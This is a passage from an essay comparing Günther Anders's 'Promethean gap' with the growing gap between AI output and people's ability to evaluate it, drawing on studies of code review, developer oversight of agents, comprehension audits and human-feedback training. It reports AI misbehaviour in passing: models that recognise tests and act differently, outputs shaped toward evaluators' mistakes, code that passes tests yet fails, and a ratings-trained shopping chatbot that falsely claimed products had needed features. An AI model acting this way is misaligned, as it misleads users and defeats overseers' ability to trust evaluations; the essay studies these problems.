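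Most of what researchers have since learned about evaluators under pressure comes from workplaces, especially in software. Programmers were among the first professionals to hand large amounts of work to AI, and they already routinely checked one another's work and kept records of it.

### Code that arrives faster than reviewers can read it

A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect, discuss and merge. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

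The company got its doubling in the tenth month. By then it was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI, and the median size had risen from 35 changed lines to 61. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
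| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests tripled, these percentages understate the change. The share that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number without a human reviewer grew roughly ninefold.

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a roughly fixed amount of careful attention to give, and nearly all the extra work seems to have gone either to machines or to people who approved it without comment.

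Review standards slipped for all pull requests at once, and reviewers were no more lenient with AI's work. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely as the others to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge.

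The available measures suggest that the software did not get worse. Developers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before. After submitting an AI-written change, a developer was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not rule out slower damage, since their measures miss undetected defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The share of changes undone is also a circular test of quality, because people undo a change only after somebody notices that it is bad, and fewer people were checking.

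A sceptic could conclude the opposite, that much of the old reviewing was unnecessary. Even before the volume of code rose, colleagues approved about half of all pull requests without comment. If they could stop reading much of the code and nothing broke, perhaps reading it had achieved little. The data are consistent with both this explanation and slow, hidden damage.

In either case, the study is strong evidence of a shortage of time but hardly any evidence of the other two. Nothing in it suggests that the reviewers were unable to judge the code they did read. It also covers only one company, which had unusually generous budgets for AI tools.

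*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports the same pressure across organisations, with pull requests arriving faster than people can review them, although one of its examples, a mid-sized company under orders to double its output, looks very much like the company that He and colleagues studied. It also describes a dispute between those who see human review as the bottleneck that keeps AI from delivering its promised gains and those who want people involved and accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM has an instruction for its own AI agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

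### What developers do instead of reading

Company records show how often people review, but not what they think as they do it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks on their own. Most used agents daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience.

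These developers do much of their work before the agent starts. They write standing instructions, forbid certain actions, draft a plan with the agent and split large tasks into small ones that they can test separately. They rarely watch the agent while it works. They review the result afterwards, and the shortages of time and expertise were most evident at this stage.

Developers run out of time to check AI-written code partly because there is so much of it and partly because they have to keep rechecking it. When a developer asks an agent to fix one fault, the agent may change other things too, so the developer has to read everything again. Reading is also slower than it used to be, because the developer didn't write the code. One developer who wanted to make a change about as small as adjusting a font size spent quite a while working out how the AI-written program fitted together.

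So the developers look for substitutes for reading the code. Some judge the agent's plan and assume the agent followed it. Many run tests and treat a pass as proof the code is correct. Others skim summaries. One developer argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the customer wanted.

Tests are also evaluators, and they can be wrong. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite earlier research on AI-written repairs that pass the tests and still don't work. If developers keep whatever passes, the formula applies to the tests just as it applied to human ratings, and faulty code can survive wherever the tests have gaps. Better tests catch more faults, but writing them requires knowing what to test for.

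A lack of expertise also limits human evaluation. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month before. He said he had read every line and that it all "looked legit". Another admitted that he usually had to trust the model when it used a software library he had never worked with. People check an agent's work most carefully when they know enough to do it themselves, even though they rely on the agent most when they know too little to notice its mistakes.

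One developer's partial solution was to give the same task to two different agents and have more confidence in the result if they agreed. How much this helps depends on whether the agents make different mistakes. If each is wrong one time in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on the same task only one time in a hundred. If they learned from similar data and evaluators, they may well go wrong on the same tasks, and then the second agent's answer adds little.

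Some developers still read the code. One insisted on approving every line of serious software because colleagues would make decisions that depended on his knowing exactly how it worked. Another checked agents' work more strictly than a person's. Dhanorkar and colleagues recorded developers' accounts of their habits but didn't count missed errors, so we can't tell from the interviews which habits let more faults through. Twelve of the 17 participants also worked at the same company as the researchers, and most of the tasks were small. Still, the participants were experienced and had good tools, and there is little reason to expect beginners to find checking the code easier.

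### The part that is still a forecast

The examples so far don't show that humans are unable in principle to evaluate AI outputs. The evaluators Wen and colleagues studied were short of time. People at the software company had too little attention to spare, and the developer who shipped a feature in Go could have asked someone who knew the language.

Direct evidence is hard to get. To show that the best human experts accept wrong answers, an experimenter has to know that the answers are wrong, which means at least one person can judge them. Researchers therefore study the problem at a lower level of ability. Bowman and colleagues gave people questions that were too hard for them but that specialists could answer, and used the specialists' answers to measure how well people did with an AI system's help. Burns and colleagues replaced the human with a weak model. These experiments are sensible,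 but applying their results to systems that surpass every specialist requires extrapolation.

The consequences of an AI output could give more direct evidence that it exceeded human evaluation. For example, the world's best engineers might approve an AI's design after years of study, and the design might then fail for a reason they could not have found. But this evidence comes late, and for some outputs, such as advice about the distant future, it might never come.

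There are reasons for scepticism besides the lack of evidence. Better systems make fewer mistakes, and in the example above the same mediocre evaluator went from 35% to 98% only because the model improved. People have also long relied on work they can't judge. Hardly any passengers can evaluate an aircraft's wing, but flying is safe because of a system of specialists, tests and accident investigations. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one, though how far that helps is a large question in itself.

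These are good reasons to doubt that evaluation must fail, but each has a weak point. As systems improve, people give them harder tasks, so the share of correct answers at the edge of their abilities need not rise. Nobody redesigns the wing thousands of times a day to please the inspectors, and if somebody did, the inspectors' approval would soon mean less. The formula implies that wherever evaluators make uneven mistakes, training on their ratings will push AI outputs towards those mistakes, but it doesn't predict whether or when those outputs will exceed what people can judge.

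Overman and Bayati write cautiously of systems that "may exceed human capabilities", and Bowman and colleagues also wrote about what systems might do. But evaluation has already become difficult in practice, even for the companies that build the most advanced models. Some of those models can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently when they do, so a good result may be weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

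The companies have responded to the volume of work much as the software company did, by giving more of the checking to machines. They increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, including in safety evaluations, which makes it harder for their staff to understand how the supervision works. Nobody can reliably verify that the supervising systems are trustworthy. Any that were trained on human ratings may have learned the evaluators' mistakes along with their standards.

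## The case that the two gaps are one problem

Several writers have applied Anders's ideas to AI, but none appears to ask whether people can tell good AI outputs from bad ones. Anyone arguing that the two gaps are one problem has to build the case from premises that different authors supplied for other purposes.

The closest work to a direct comparison is Hecker's (2018) Cambridge dissertation, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, which sets Heidegger, Arendt and Anders beside early research on AI safety. It calls the dangers they describe "structurally the same", with some caveats. On Hecker's account, they share a way of seeing the world in which everything is raw material. Anders wrote that an atom bomb treats a human being and a loaf of bread alike, as matter to irradiate. Hecker compares this with AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that an AI need not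 hate people to destroy them, because it could find another use for their atoms. The parallel is a good one, but it concerns what a machine's model of the world leaves out, not whether people can judge the machine's work.

Schwarz starts from responsibility instead. In *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley* (2019), she argued that people's capacity for responsibility will waste away unless they exercise their moral imagination. Her later essay for Political Theology Network applies Anders to systems that write texts, sort job applicants and make decisions about life and death. Christian Fuchs, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, applies Anders to "big data" and argues that machines cannot make moral or political judgements. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites Anders for a different idea, the fear that AI will surpass human beings.

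One claim in Schwarz's later essay does point towards the evaluation gap. She writes that as a technology's effects grow, people become less able to understand what those effects mean. If people lose understanding as well as feeling, Anders may have described a problem that affects people who evaluate AI outputs as well as people who drop bombs.

### A thing that fits no category

Anders described an intellectual failure as well as an emotional one, which weakens the objection that he worried about feeling while AI researchers worry about judgement. In "Commandments" he wrote that people cannot conceive of the bomb, because every category they try to put it in is wrong. Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* describes the gap as a "conceptual deficiency" that keeps people from understanding their own devices.

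Putting something in the wrong category leads us to misjudge it, because the category determines the criteria we use. A general who takes the hydrogen bomb for a weapon will ask about its power, accuracy and cost, and he will rate a bomb more highly if it improves on all three. He can measure all of these correctly and still misunderstand the bomb, which on Anders's view was never a usable means to anything.

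Evaluators of AI outputs can make a similar mistake. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which concerns the use of AI agents for AI safety research, predicts that agents will make errors unlike human ones. Reviewers of scientific papers know how people go wrong, so they check, for instance, whether the author chose a flattering comparison or dropped an awkward result. A reviewer who treats an agent's paper like a colleague's will make the same checks and may miss an error that no colleague would make.

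Category mistakes seem easier to correct than a failure to feel, but learning that a category is wrong does not supply the right one. Anders explained in print why the bomb is not a weapon, but he thought no category fit it, so someone who accepts his argument still lacks a standard to judge the bomb by. Reviewers can study how AI agents go wrong, and AI outputs are a less extreme case, since a proof or a computer program is a familiar kind of thing even when its faults are strange.

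The English word "conceive" may also make Anders's idea sound more intellectual than he intended. His German term for the capacity that lags behind, *Vorstellung*, covers picturing a thing as well as having a concept of it.

Even so, the argument partly supports the claim that the same human capacity falls short in both cases, because in each people lack concepts they would need to judge soundly. Whether the gaps share a cause or a remedy remains open.

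### Arendt on thought, Wiener on time

Arendt feared that people would be unable to think and speak about what they can do. Her fear does not involve feeling, and it describes exactly the difficulty evaluators face with some kinds of AI output. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts tasks on which a number shows progress with conceptual research, where evaluation may come down to "humans think about it". A laboratory can measure whether a new method trains a model faster, but it has no such measurement for an argument about what honesty would mean in a machine. An evaluator who cannot think that argument through has little else to judge it by.

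Hecker points to a further premise in Arendt, that the modern maker "can know only what he has made himself". On Hecker's reading, people could be sure they had understood something in nature only once they could reproduce it with a working device. AI undermines this test. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who describes AI as "grown more than designed" and says that nobody can fully describe its overall behaviour. If a company can build a working system without understanding it, success in building one no longer proves much about what its makers know. The physicists who designed the hydrogen bomb understood how it worked, so on this point Arendt is closer than Anders to the AI researchers.

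Arendt's argument therefore meets the test about capacity, at least for work that people can judge only by thinking about it. It does less to show that the two gaps compare the same kinds of thing, because she had in mind things that humans do.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener reported in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that programs that learned to play checkers could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

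Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand every element of any machine they build. But he worried that this understanding might come only after the machine had finished its task, so that human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He also thought this kind of programming left designers and operators without an effective understanding of many of the steps a machine took to reach its conclusions.

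One of his examples is a factory that a machine runs so as to make as many bottles as possible. The owner may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A simple product captures the problem:

harm before correction = speed of the process × time people need to notice and stop it

At 100,000 bottles a day, a six-month delay leaves about 18 million bottles that nobody wants. If the machine becomes ten times faster and the owner doesn't change, the same delay leaves 180 million. The owner's judgement is as good as before, but it now comes too late to save him. A nuclear strike is an extreme case, because so much of the harm is immediate that criticism afterwards can do very little.

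An off switch is not enough by itself, because people may not know when to use it. Wiener compared people in charge of fast machines to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they get no information about the position of their limbs.

Wiener then turned to the development of science, a process much slower than a human life. He thought that the fast machine and slow science raised "problems of the same sort", because in each case two parties that work at different speeds have to act together. An individual scientist, he wrote, sees only a small part of science's development and can only partly check whether it serves the ends that scientist cares about. Checking requires looking ahead with imagination, and Wiener closed the article by urging people to exert "the full strength of our imagination".

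Wiener's account offers a common cause and a common remedy to anyone who thinks the two gaps are one problem. He argues that things people have set going can move faster than people can understand them, so people have to do much of their thinking in advance. The weak point is that the imagination he asks for is mostly foresight, since the owner of the bottle factory in his example needs to forecast sales but doesn't have to feel anything about the bottles.

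### Anders on computers

Anders also wrote about computers. *The Obsolescence of the Human* includes a story about a decision in the Korean War and General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces. In Fuchs's *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, MacArthur feeds data into a computer to calculate whether the United States should intervene. In Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents*, an "electronic brain" takes over MacArthur's strategic decisions. The two retellings disagree about whether he used the machine or was replaced by it, and so about who gave up the responsibility. Neither offers any evidence apart from Anders that a computer decided anything in Korea, so it is safer to treat the story as a parable than as history.

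In both versions, the machine could work only with the data people were able to feed it. In Fuchs's account, this meant data that could easily be turned into numbers, and people's deaths and the devastation of countries became figures of profit and loss.

Training on human feedback involves a similar reduction, because anything the reward model's single number doesn't capture has no influence on the training. But the people in the Korean story handed over a judgement they could have made themselves, whereas the evaluation gap concerns judgements that people lack the time or ability to make. Anders described machines that take on responsibility while humans stand by "washing their hands in innocence", in Schwarz's translation for Political Theology Network. That description fits a reviewer who approves unread code much better than one who reads the code carefully and misses the fault.

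In the second volume of the book, from 1980, Anders came closer to the evaluation gap. He wrote that in one second a computer can produce a thousand times more data than a thousand workers could produce in a thousand hours, and more than a thousand people could use in a thousand hours. Those thousand people would work a million hours in total, so on Anders's figures one second of computing yields more data than one person could use in about 500 years of full-time work.

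The figures are there for effect, but the passage compares what a machine produces with what people can take in, as AI researchers do. It therefore meets the test about comparing the same kinds of thing. It also suggests a shared cause, since machines get faster while readers do not. However, it describes a shortage of time. Anders wrote about *using* data, and people can sometimes check a sample of something they could never use in full.

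Anyone who argues that the two gaps are one problem still has to find something in Anders that corresponds to training on human feedback. The best candidate is Promethean shame. In her Political Theology Network essay, Schwarz explains that people who feel this shame come to measure their own worth, and even their moral standards, by the speed and precision of machines. For example, an editor who reads AI-written prose all day may start to mark human writers down for not sounding like it.

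Training on human feedback adapts the machine to its evaluators, while Promethean shame adapts the evaluators to the machine. Both bring the evaluators' standards and the machine's outputs closer together, which makes approval weaker evidence of quality. They could also happen at once and reinforce each other. But the mechanisms are different even though their effects are similar, so the resemblance only partly meets the test about causes.

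### AI research that outruns its makers

The case that the two gaps are one problem is strongest at AI companies, which now use AI systems to develop the next ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects the companies' own figures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reported that in August 2026 its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development, and that AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

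On this scale, an AI leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the result. The definition doesn't require the person to understand the work. The figures come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic noted in its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

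Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI say they are losing track of their work. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that people there are losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research done by models. A colleague who posts under the name roon wrote that they have to get a second copy of the model Astra to read what the first has produced. He thought people were still reading the code about a generation of models earlier. This is very close to the dependence on thinking machines that Arendt feared in 1958. Three remarks are thin evidence, though, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a measure of how well its staff understand their work.

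Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define what is at stake. People have oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it, for example by reviewing outputs for errors. The *oversight gap* is then a subtraction:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Chan and colleagues also distinguish the oversight that an organisation achieves from its capacity for oversight, which includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. A company may leave some of this capacity unused to save money or through negligence. Suppose a laboratory's work needs 1,000 hours of careful review a week, and its staff could do 700 but do only 500. Of the 500-hour gap, the laboratory lacks the capacity for 300 hours and has chosen not to do the other 200. Anders would have recognised those 200 hours as the kind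 of negligence he condemned.

Automation could widen the gap or narrow it. Results may rest on mathematics that nobody at the company knows, and researchers who no longer do the work by hand may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. They also have more to review, and each decision may matter more if progress speeds up. But AI systems leave detailed logs, they can be monitored constantly in a way human colleagues would not tolerate, and better systems may make fewer mistakes. Automation could also free researchers to spend more time on oversight. Chan and colleagues propose measurements because nobody yet knows which effects will be larger.

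This setting eases the doubt about whether an AI system's output counts as something people have made. Inside a laboratory, people set the goal, direct the agents, accept the results and build them into the next model. Bodkin and colleagues hold whoever directed the work and accepted its results accountable for all of it, however much AI did. The hydrogen bomb was also the work of many people. In both cases an organisation makes something its own members fail to grasp, so both gaps lie between what an organisation makes and what its members understand.

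On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page proof that, if correct, settles a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. About ten thousand software agents produced it in 88 hours. Gamburd wrote soon afterwards that nobody had publicly claimed to have read it in full. One of the company's researchers compared the staff's role to a bumblebee carrying pollen from group to group.

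In this setting, the two gaps may also share a more specific cause than speed. Anders blamed a division of labour in which each specialist works conscientiously but nobody is in a position to judge the whole deed. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes a similar failure in AI safety research. Even if every result is correct, people may combine the results into a safety assessment that is far too confident. A hundred agents could each properly test one component of a new model, and a manager could conclude from their good reports that the model is safe, although nobody had tested how the components behave together. Dividing the work in this way, with nobody to judge the whole, widens both gaps. It explains only part of the evaluation gap, since the paper also predicts that training will concentrate agents' mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

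Bodkin and colleagues propose a remedy, the *comprehension audit*, which tests the people instead of their product. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too hard for experts to understand, so they think that companies can still insist on understanding. An audit has four steps:

1. Independent auditors follow the company's work and choose a contribution, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change in how a model learns.
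2. The people responsible for it explain it in a meeting without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis.
3. The auditors grade the group's understanding. Between them, the members need a deep understanding of the design, the process and how the implementation behaves, and a good familiarity with the findings. They don't have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because the industry as a whole cannot do so.
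4. If the group fails, it stops developing the contribution and holds back any release that depends on it until it has put the failure right. Repeated failures can cost a unit its authority to release anything and force it to withdraw earlier releases.

According to Bodkin and colleagues, no published scheme for advanced AI makes this kind of understanding a condition of carrying on.

The audit can fairly claim to address both gaps, because it makes people answer for what they have made and is meant to make them check it better as a result. Some evidence suggests that this could work. Bodkin and colleagues cite 1996 experiments by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who saw themselves as accountable for their decisions checked more and were less inclined to defer to automation. If a stronger sense of responsibility improves checking, the capacity that concerned Anders and the capacity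 that evaluators need are at least connected.

But answering to an examiner is different from feeling responsible for strangers. A researcher could pass a comprehension audit by explaining every design choice in a new model, yet never picture what the model might do to people. The designers of the hydrogen bomb could probably have passed one too, which suggests that the audit doesn't test for what Anders thought they lacked.

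## The case that they share only a metaphor

One view is that the two gaps are different problems that share only the image of something racing ahead while people lag behind. On this view, they differ in what people have to judge, which capacity fails them, who makes the thing and what goes wrong as a result. For example, bomb designers could pass a comprehension audit without feeling what their bomb would do to a city.

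### Where the two gaps part

Anders took for granted that the bomb worked, and every improvement in its reliability made the Promethean gap more dangerous. Reliability has the opposite effect on the evaluation gap. If an AI system's proofs were always correct, accepting them would harm nobody, even if people still couldn't check them. Anders was concerned with the effects of a product that people know will work, whereas an evaluator has to find out whether the product is any good. An AI system might design a weapon that works perfectly, but the danger would then be the one Anders described, and it would hardly matter that a machine had designed the weapon.

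The capacities also differ, though not simply as feeling differs from thinking, since Anders called people unequal to the bomb "linguistically, intellectually, and emotionally" in *Reflections*. They differ more clearly in what counts as success. An evaluator succeeds if her verdict matches the quality of the work, while a person closes Anders's gap if his response matches the size of the deed. Researchers who know the right answers can score an evaluator, as Wen and colleagues did, but nobody has a correct answer for how much to grieve for a hundred thousand strangers. An evaluator may not need feelings at all, since software can check some proofs line by line.

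The hydrogen bomb's designers wanted a large explosion, and the difficulty of imagining the result was a by-product. Training an AI system on human ratings, by contrast, fits its outputs to the judgement of the people who check them, including their mistakes. Anders complained about something slightly similar in *Commandments*. He considered the name "Operation Grandpa", given to one hydrogen bomb explosion, a deliberate fraud because a cheerful label makes an explosion easier to ignore. But people can disregard the label more easily than an evaluator can separate an AI output's appeal from its content, because training shaped both the appeal and the content.

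The two problems also lead to different harms. Anders feared that nobody would hold back from a terrible act. In oversight, developers may train a model on a wrong rating, or somebody may rely on faulty work. Anders also saw little danger of too much fear, and told people to "have the courage to be afraid", but evaluators can be too strict. An evaluator who distrusts everything she can't follow will reject good proofs and safe designs, and the model will learn from those rejections as well.

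### A working bomb and a broken proof

These differences could still be aspects of a single failure. One way to test this is to look for cases where each gap occurs without the other. Neurologists reason the same way when they infer that, if one patient speaks fluently but can't understand speech and another understands it but can't speak, the two abilities must be at least partly separate, even though healthy people use them together.

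If engineers want a hydrogen bomb with a certain explosive power that an aircraft can carry, a successful test can show that they have built one. They have then evaluated the bomb as well as anyone could ask, yet none of them can adequately imagine its use.

At first this was not true. The hydrogen bomb was still an idea in October 1949, when the General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, reported on whether to pursue it. They put the chance of producing one within five years at better than even, but warned that theory could not show whether a particular design would work without a test. Anders objected to calling such tests experiments because experiments stay inside the laboratory, while fallout had contaminated Japanese fishermen. Testing the bomb was therefore already a way of using it, but the tests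 did show whether it worked, so the example holds for the tested bombs of Anders's time.

Evaluators can fail where there is nothing to mourn, as when every reader of a long proof in pure mathematics misses an error. Something close to this happened to the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky. From 1993, several groups studied one of his papers in seminars and used it in their own work, but nobody noticed a mistake in the proof of a key lemma, a smaller result on which the larger ones depended. Voevodsky discovered it only in 1999 or 2000, when a colleague was checking every step of his lectures. He later told Nautilus magazine that a technical argument by a trusted author, if it is hard to check and looks like arguments known to be correct, "is hardly ever checked in detail".

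AI systems can now produce such proofs in bulk. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers, written largely by an unreleased model. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 more. Readers may take much longer to find the remaining errors. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results come with a proof that a computer can check. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the papers to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

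Some of the papers are also very hard to read. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The colleague would have rejected it immediately if he had received it as a journal editor.

None of this requires a greater capacity for grief. A sign error in pure mathematics may embarrass some people and waste months of their work, but anyone can imagine those consequences.

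| | Can people tell whether it works? | Can people picture its effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen knife | Yes | Yes |
| Tested hydrogen bomb | Yes | No |
| Long proof with a hidden error | No | Yes |
| AI system's plan for running a country's power grid | Perhaps not | Perhaps not |

The bomb and the proof show that one gap can exist without the other. But the gaps may still be connected in the case of the power grid, where people may face both at once.

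### Whether evaluation can leave out the consequences

Someone who thinks the gaps are one problem can object that the engineers have checked the bomb's power and weight but haven't really evaluated it, because a full evaluation would include what it does to people. On this view, nobody can evaluate the bomb without being able to imagine those effects.

Anders would have welcomed the wider standard. Kant's test for an action was whether everyone could act on the same maxim, or principle. In *Commandments*, Anders extended the test to objects, arguing that people should have and use only things whose built-in maxims they could adopt as their own. He thought a senior official in the atomic field would find hardly anything evil in his own conscience, and so should examine his instruments instead. Dawsey describes how this thinking led Anders towards a "product critique", an inquiry into whether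 people should accept or refuse whole ranges of products.

But people did evaluate the bomb's consequences before anyone knew whether it would work. Six members of the General Advisory Committee wrote that using it would involve "a decision to slaughter a vast number of civilians" and that it might become a weapon of genocide. In a separate opinion, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". The committee also considered the narrow sort of evaluation, but could not tell whether the new bomb would be cheaper or more expensive than existing ones for the area it could damage.

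The government also had an estimate of the hydrogen bomb's effects. A memorandum in the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* shows that members of the Atomic Energy Commission expected the bomb to obliterate 100 or more square miles. The government still overruled its advisers. In 1975 Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* concluded that the advisers had been basically correct.

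The advisers may have reached their verdict without imagining the victims, since most of their reasons required little imagination. They cited the area the bomb would destroy, the absence of any upper limit on its power, and the atomic bombs that the United States could already use for retaliation. This suggests that people can judge consequences soundly even if their feelings lag far behind. But committee reports seldom record what members felt. If horror led Fermi and Rabi to their conclusion, imagination helped them evaluate the bomb, and Anders was wrong to think that nobody is immune to the gap.

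A similar objection about AI is that people evaluating a system's advice have to imagine what would happen if somebody followed it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that ratings can go badly wrong at this step, even when the advice is about shopping.

Researchers trained two versions of a chatbot that helps customers choose a product. One learned from ratings of the conversation alone, and the other from ratings that also took account of a simulated outcome, such as whether the television a customer bought had the resolution they needed. During training, a larger language model played the customers and supplied the outcomes. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, then rated it again after those who had bought something learned whether it met their requirements.

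| Chatbot learned from | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Average value of the decision | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The value of a decision was 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product, less for buying a more expensive suitable one, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable.

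Before people knew the outcome, they liked both chatbots about equally, although one gave much worse advice. Training on immediate ratings rewards a chatbot for raising customers' expectations, and in one test such a chatbot falsely claimed that two products had the feature the customer needed. So the objection is right that evaluating advice can depend on foreseeing its effects.

But these customers could easily imagine life with the wrong television. They lacked a fact, and once they had it, their average rating of the worse chatbot fell by more than a point. Anders's gap is what remains after people know the facts. The kind of imagination that Liang and colleagues found lacking is closer to forecasting, and they improved the ratings by showing evaluators simulated outcomes so that evaluators didn't have to forecast. These outcomes didn't have to be accurate, as long as nothing the chatbot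 said could influence them.

Larger plans are harder to separate from Anders's concerns. Suppose an AI system proposes a way to ration electricity during a heatwave that saves a lot of money but leads to twenty thousand more deaths among old people who live alone. An evaluator might forecast the deaths correctly and still misjudge the plan, because reading the number doesn't make her feel enough to give those deaths their due weight. Anders's gap is part of the evaluation gap for outputs like this, though not for a proof.

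### When nobody is to blame

Responsibility might seem to connect the two gaps, since Anders listed it among the capacities that fall short and writers on AI also worry about it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it. People can lack that control when machines keep learning while they operate.

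One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, in which nobody had enough control to be fairly blamed.

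The responsibility gap differs from the other two because it comes from people's inability to predict and control a machine. The lift did something its makers did not expect, but anyone can picture a missed meeting and see that half an hour is too long to wait for a lift, so neither imagination nor evaluation failed. Anders also wrote that no one could be held accountable for the bomb, which does what its makers built it to do, but his reasons were the number of people involved and the size of the effects.

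Feeling responsible is also different from being to blame. The designer of the lift might feel responsible for the missed meeting although nobody could fairly blame her, while a bomber who deserves blame might not feel responsible at all.

Matthias comes closer to the evaluation gap when he discusses supervision. He argues that people can't supervise a machine that has information they lack or works too fast for them to control. He adds that having an expert check every result would often defeat the purpose of using the machine. His example is a system that looks for lung cancer in microscope images. It is meant for places without an experienced pathologist, which wouldn't need it if they had an expert to check its diagnoses.

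Philosophers still disagree about whether responsibility gaps exist. *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) distinguishes writers who accept them, those who accept them but think they can be solved, and those who deny them. Calderonio's own argument concerns who makes an AI system's outputs. He imagines an automated car factory that starts only when a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots change the design to build the car without it. Calderonio argues that the robots haven't decided anything, because they only carried out a program that a person started.

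If Calderonio is right, people remain the source of whatever an AI system produces, and the difference between the makers shrinks. But he concedes that it may be too much to hold the person at the button responsible for the whole result. That person may also know nothing about the redesigned car. Anders's bomber also only sets off a process that others prepared, but he knows what kind of result to expect. Even if people are ultimately responsible for both products, they start with very different knowledge of what they have produced.

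### Distinct gaps that make each other worse

On an intermediate view, the gaps are different in kind but can cause or worsen each other. Even without a causal link, they can combine. To stop a dangerous output, people have to recognise the danger and then hold back:

chance of stopping it = chance that people recognise the danger × chance that they hold back once they do

To stop a dangerous AI output, people must recognise the danger and then hold back. The evaluation gap lowers the chance that they recognise it, and the Promethean gap lowers the chance that they hold back once they do. In 1949 the advisers recognised the danger of the hydrogen bomb, but the government went ahead. When a flaw is hidden, nobody gets as far as deciding whether to hold back. If both chances are 90%, people stop 81% of dangerous outputs. This falls to 45% if one chance drops to 50%, and to 25% if both do.

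The gaps may also be causally linked. People who can't judge a system's work may be unable to picture what will happen when they deploy it, because they don't know what kind of mistakes it makes. The designers of the cancer system that Matthias describes made it much more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a cancer. Anyone who knows this can picture a typical victim, a healthy person who is told they have cancer and suffers the worry and expense. If nobody knew it, imagining whom the system might hurt would be much harder.

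Influence can also run in the other direction, because people who don't feel how much is at stake have less reason to check carefully. Anders thought the division of labour encouraged this attitude, because people saw the bomb as a matter for politicians and the military. Once they believed they were not allowed to concern themselves with the problem, they soon felt they did not need to. A reviewer who regards safety as another department's job might similarly approve an AI system's work without checking it carefully.

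Anders described something like both directions without separating them. In *Reflections*, he called computers "electronic oracles" to which people had handed over their bad conscience. He argued that once a machine starts calculating the best means to a goal, its operators forget to ask whether the goal is right. He also argued that nobody dares to mistrust the answer, because that would call their whole mechanised way of life into question.

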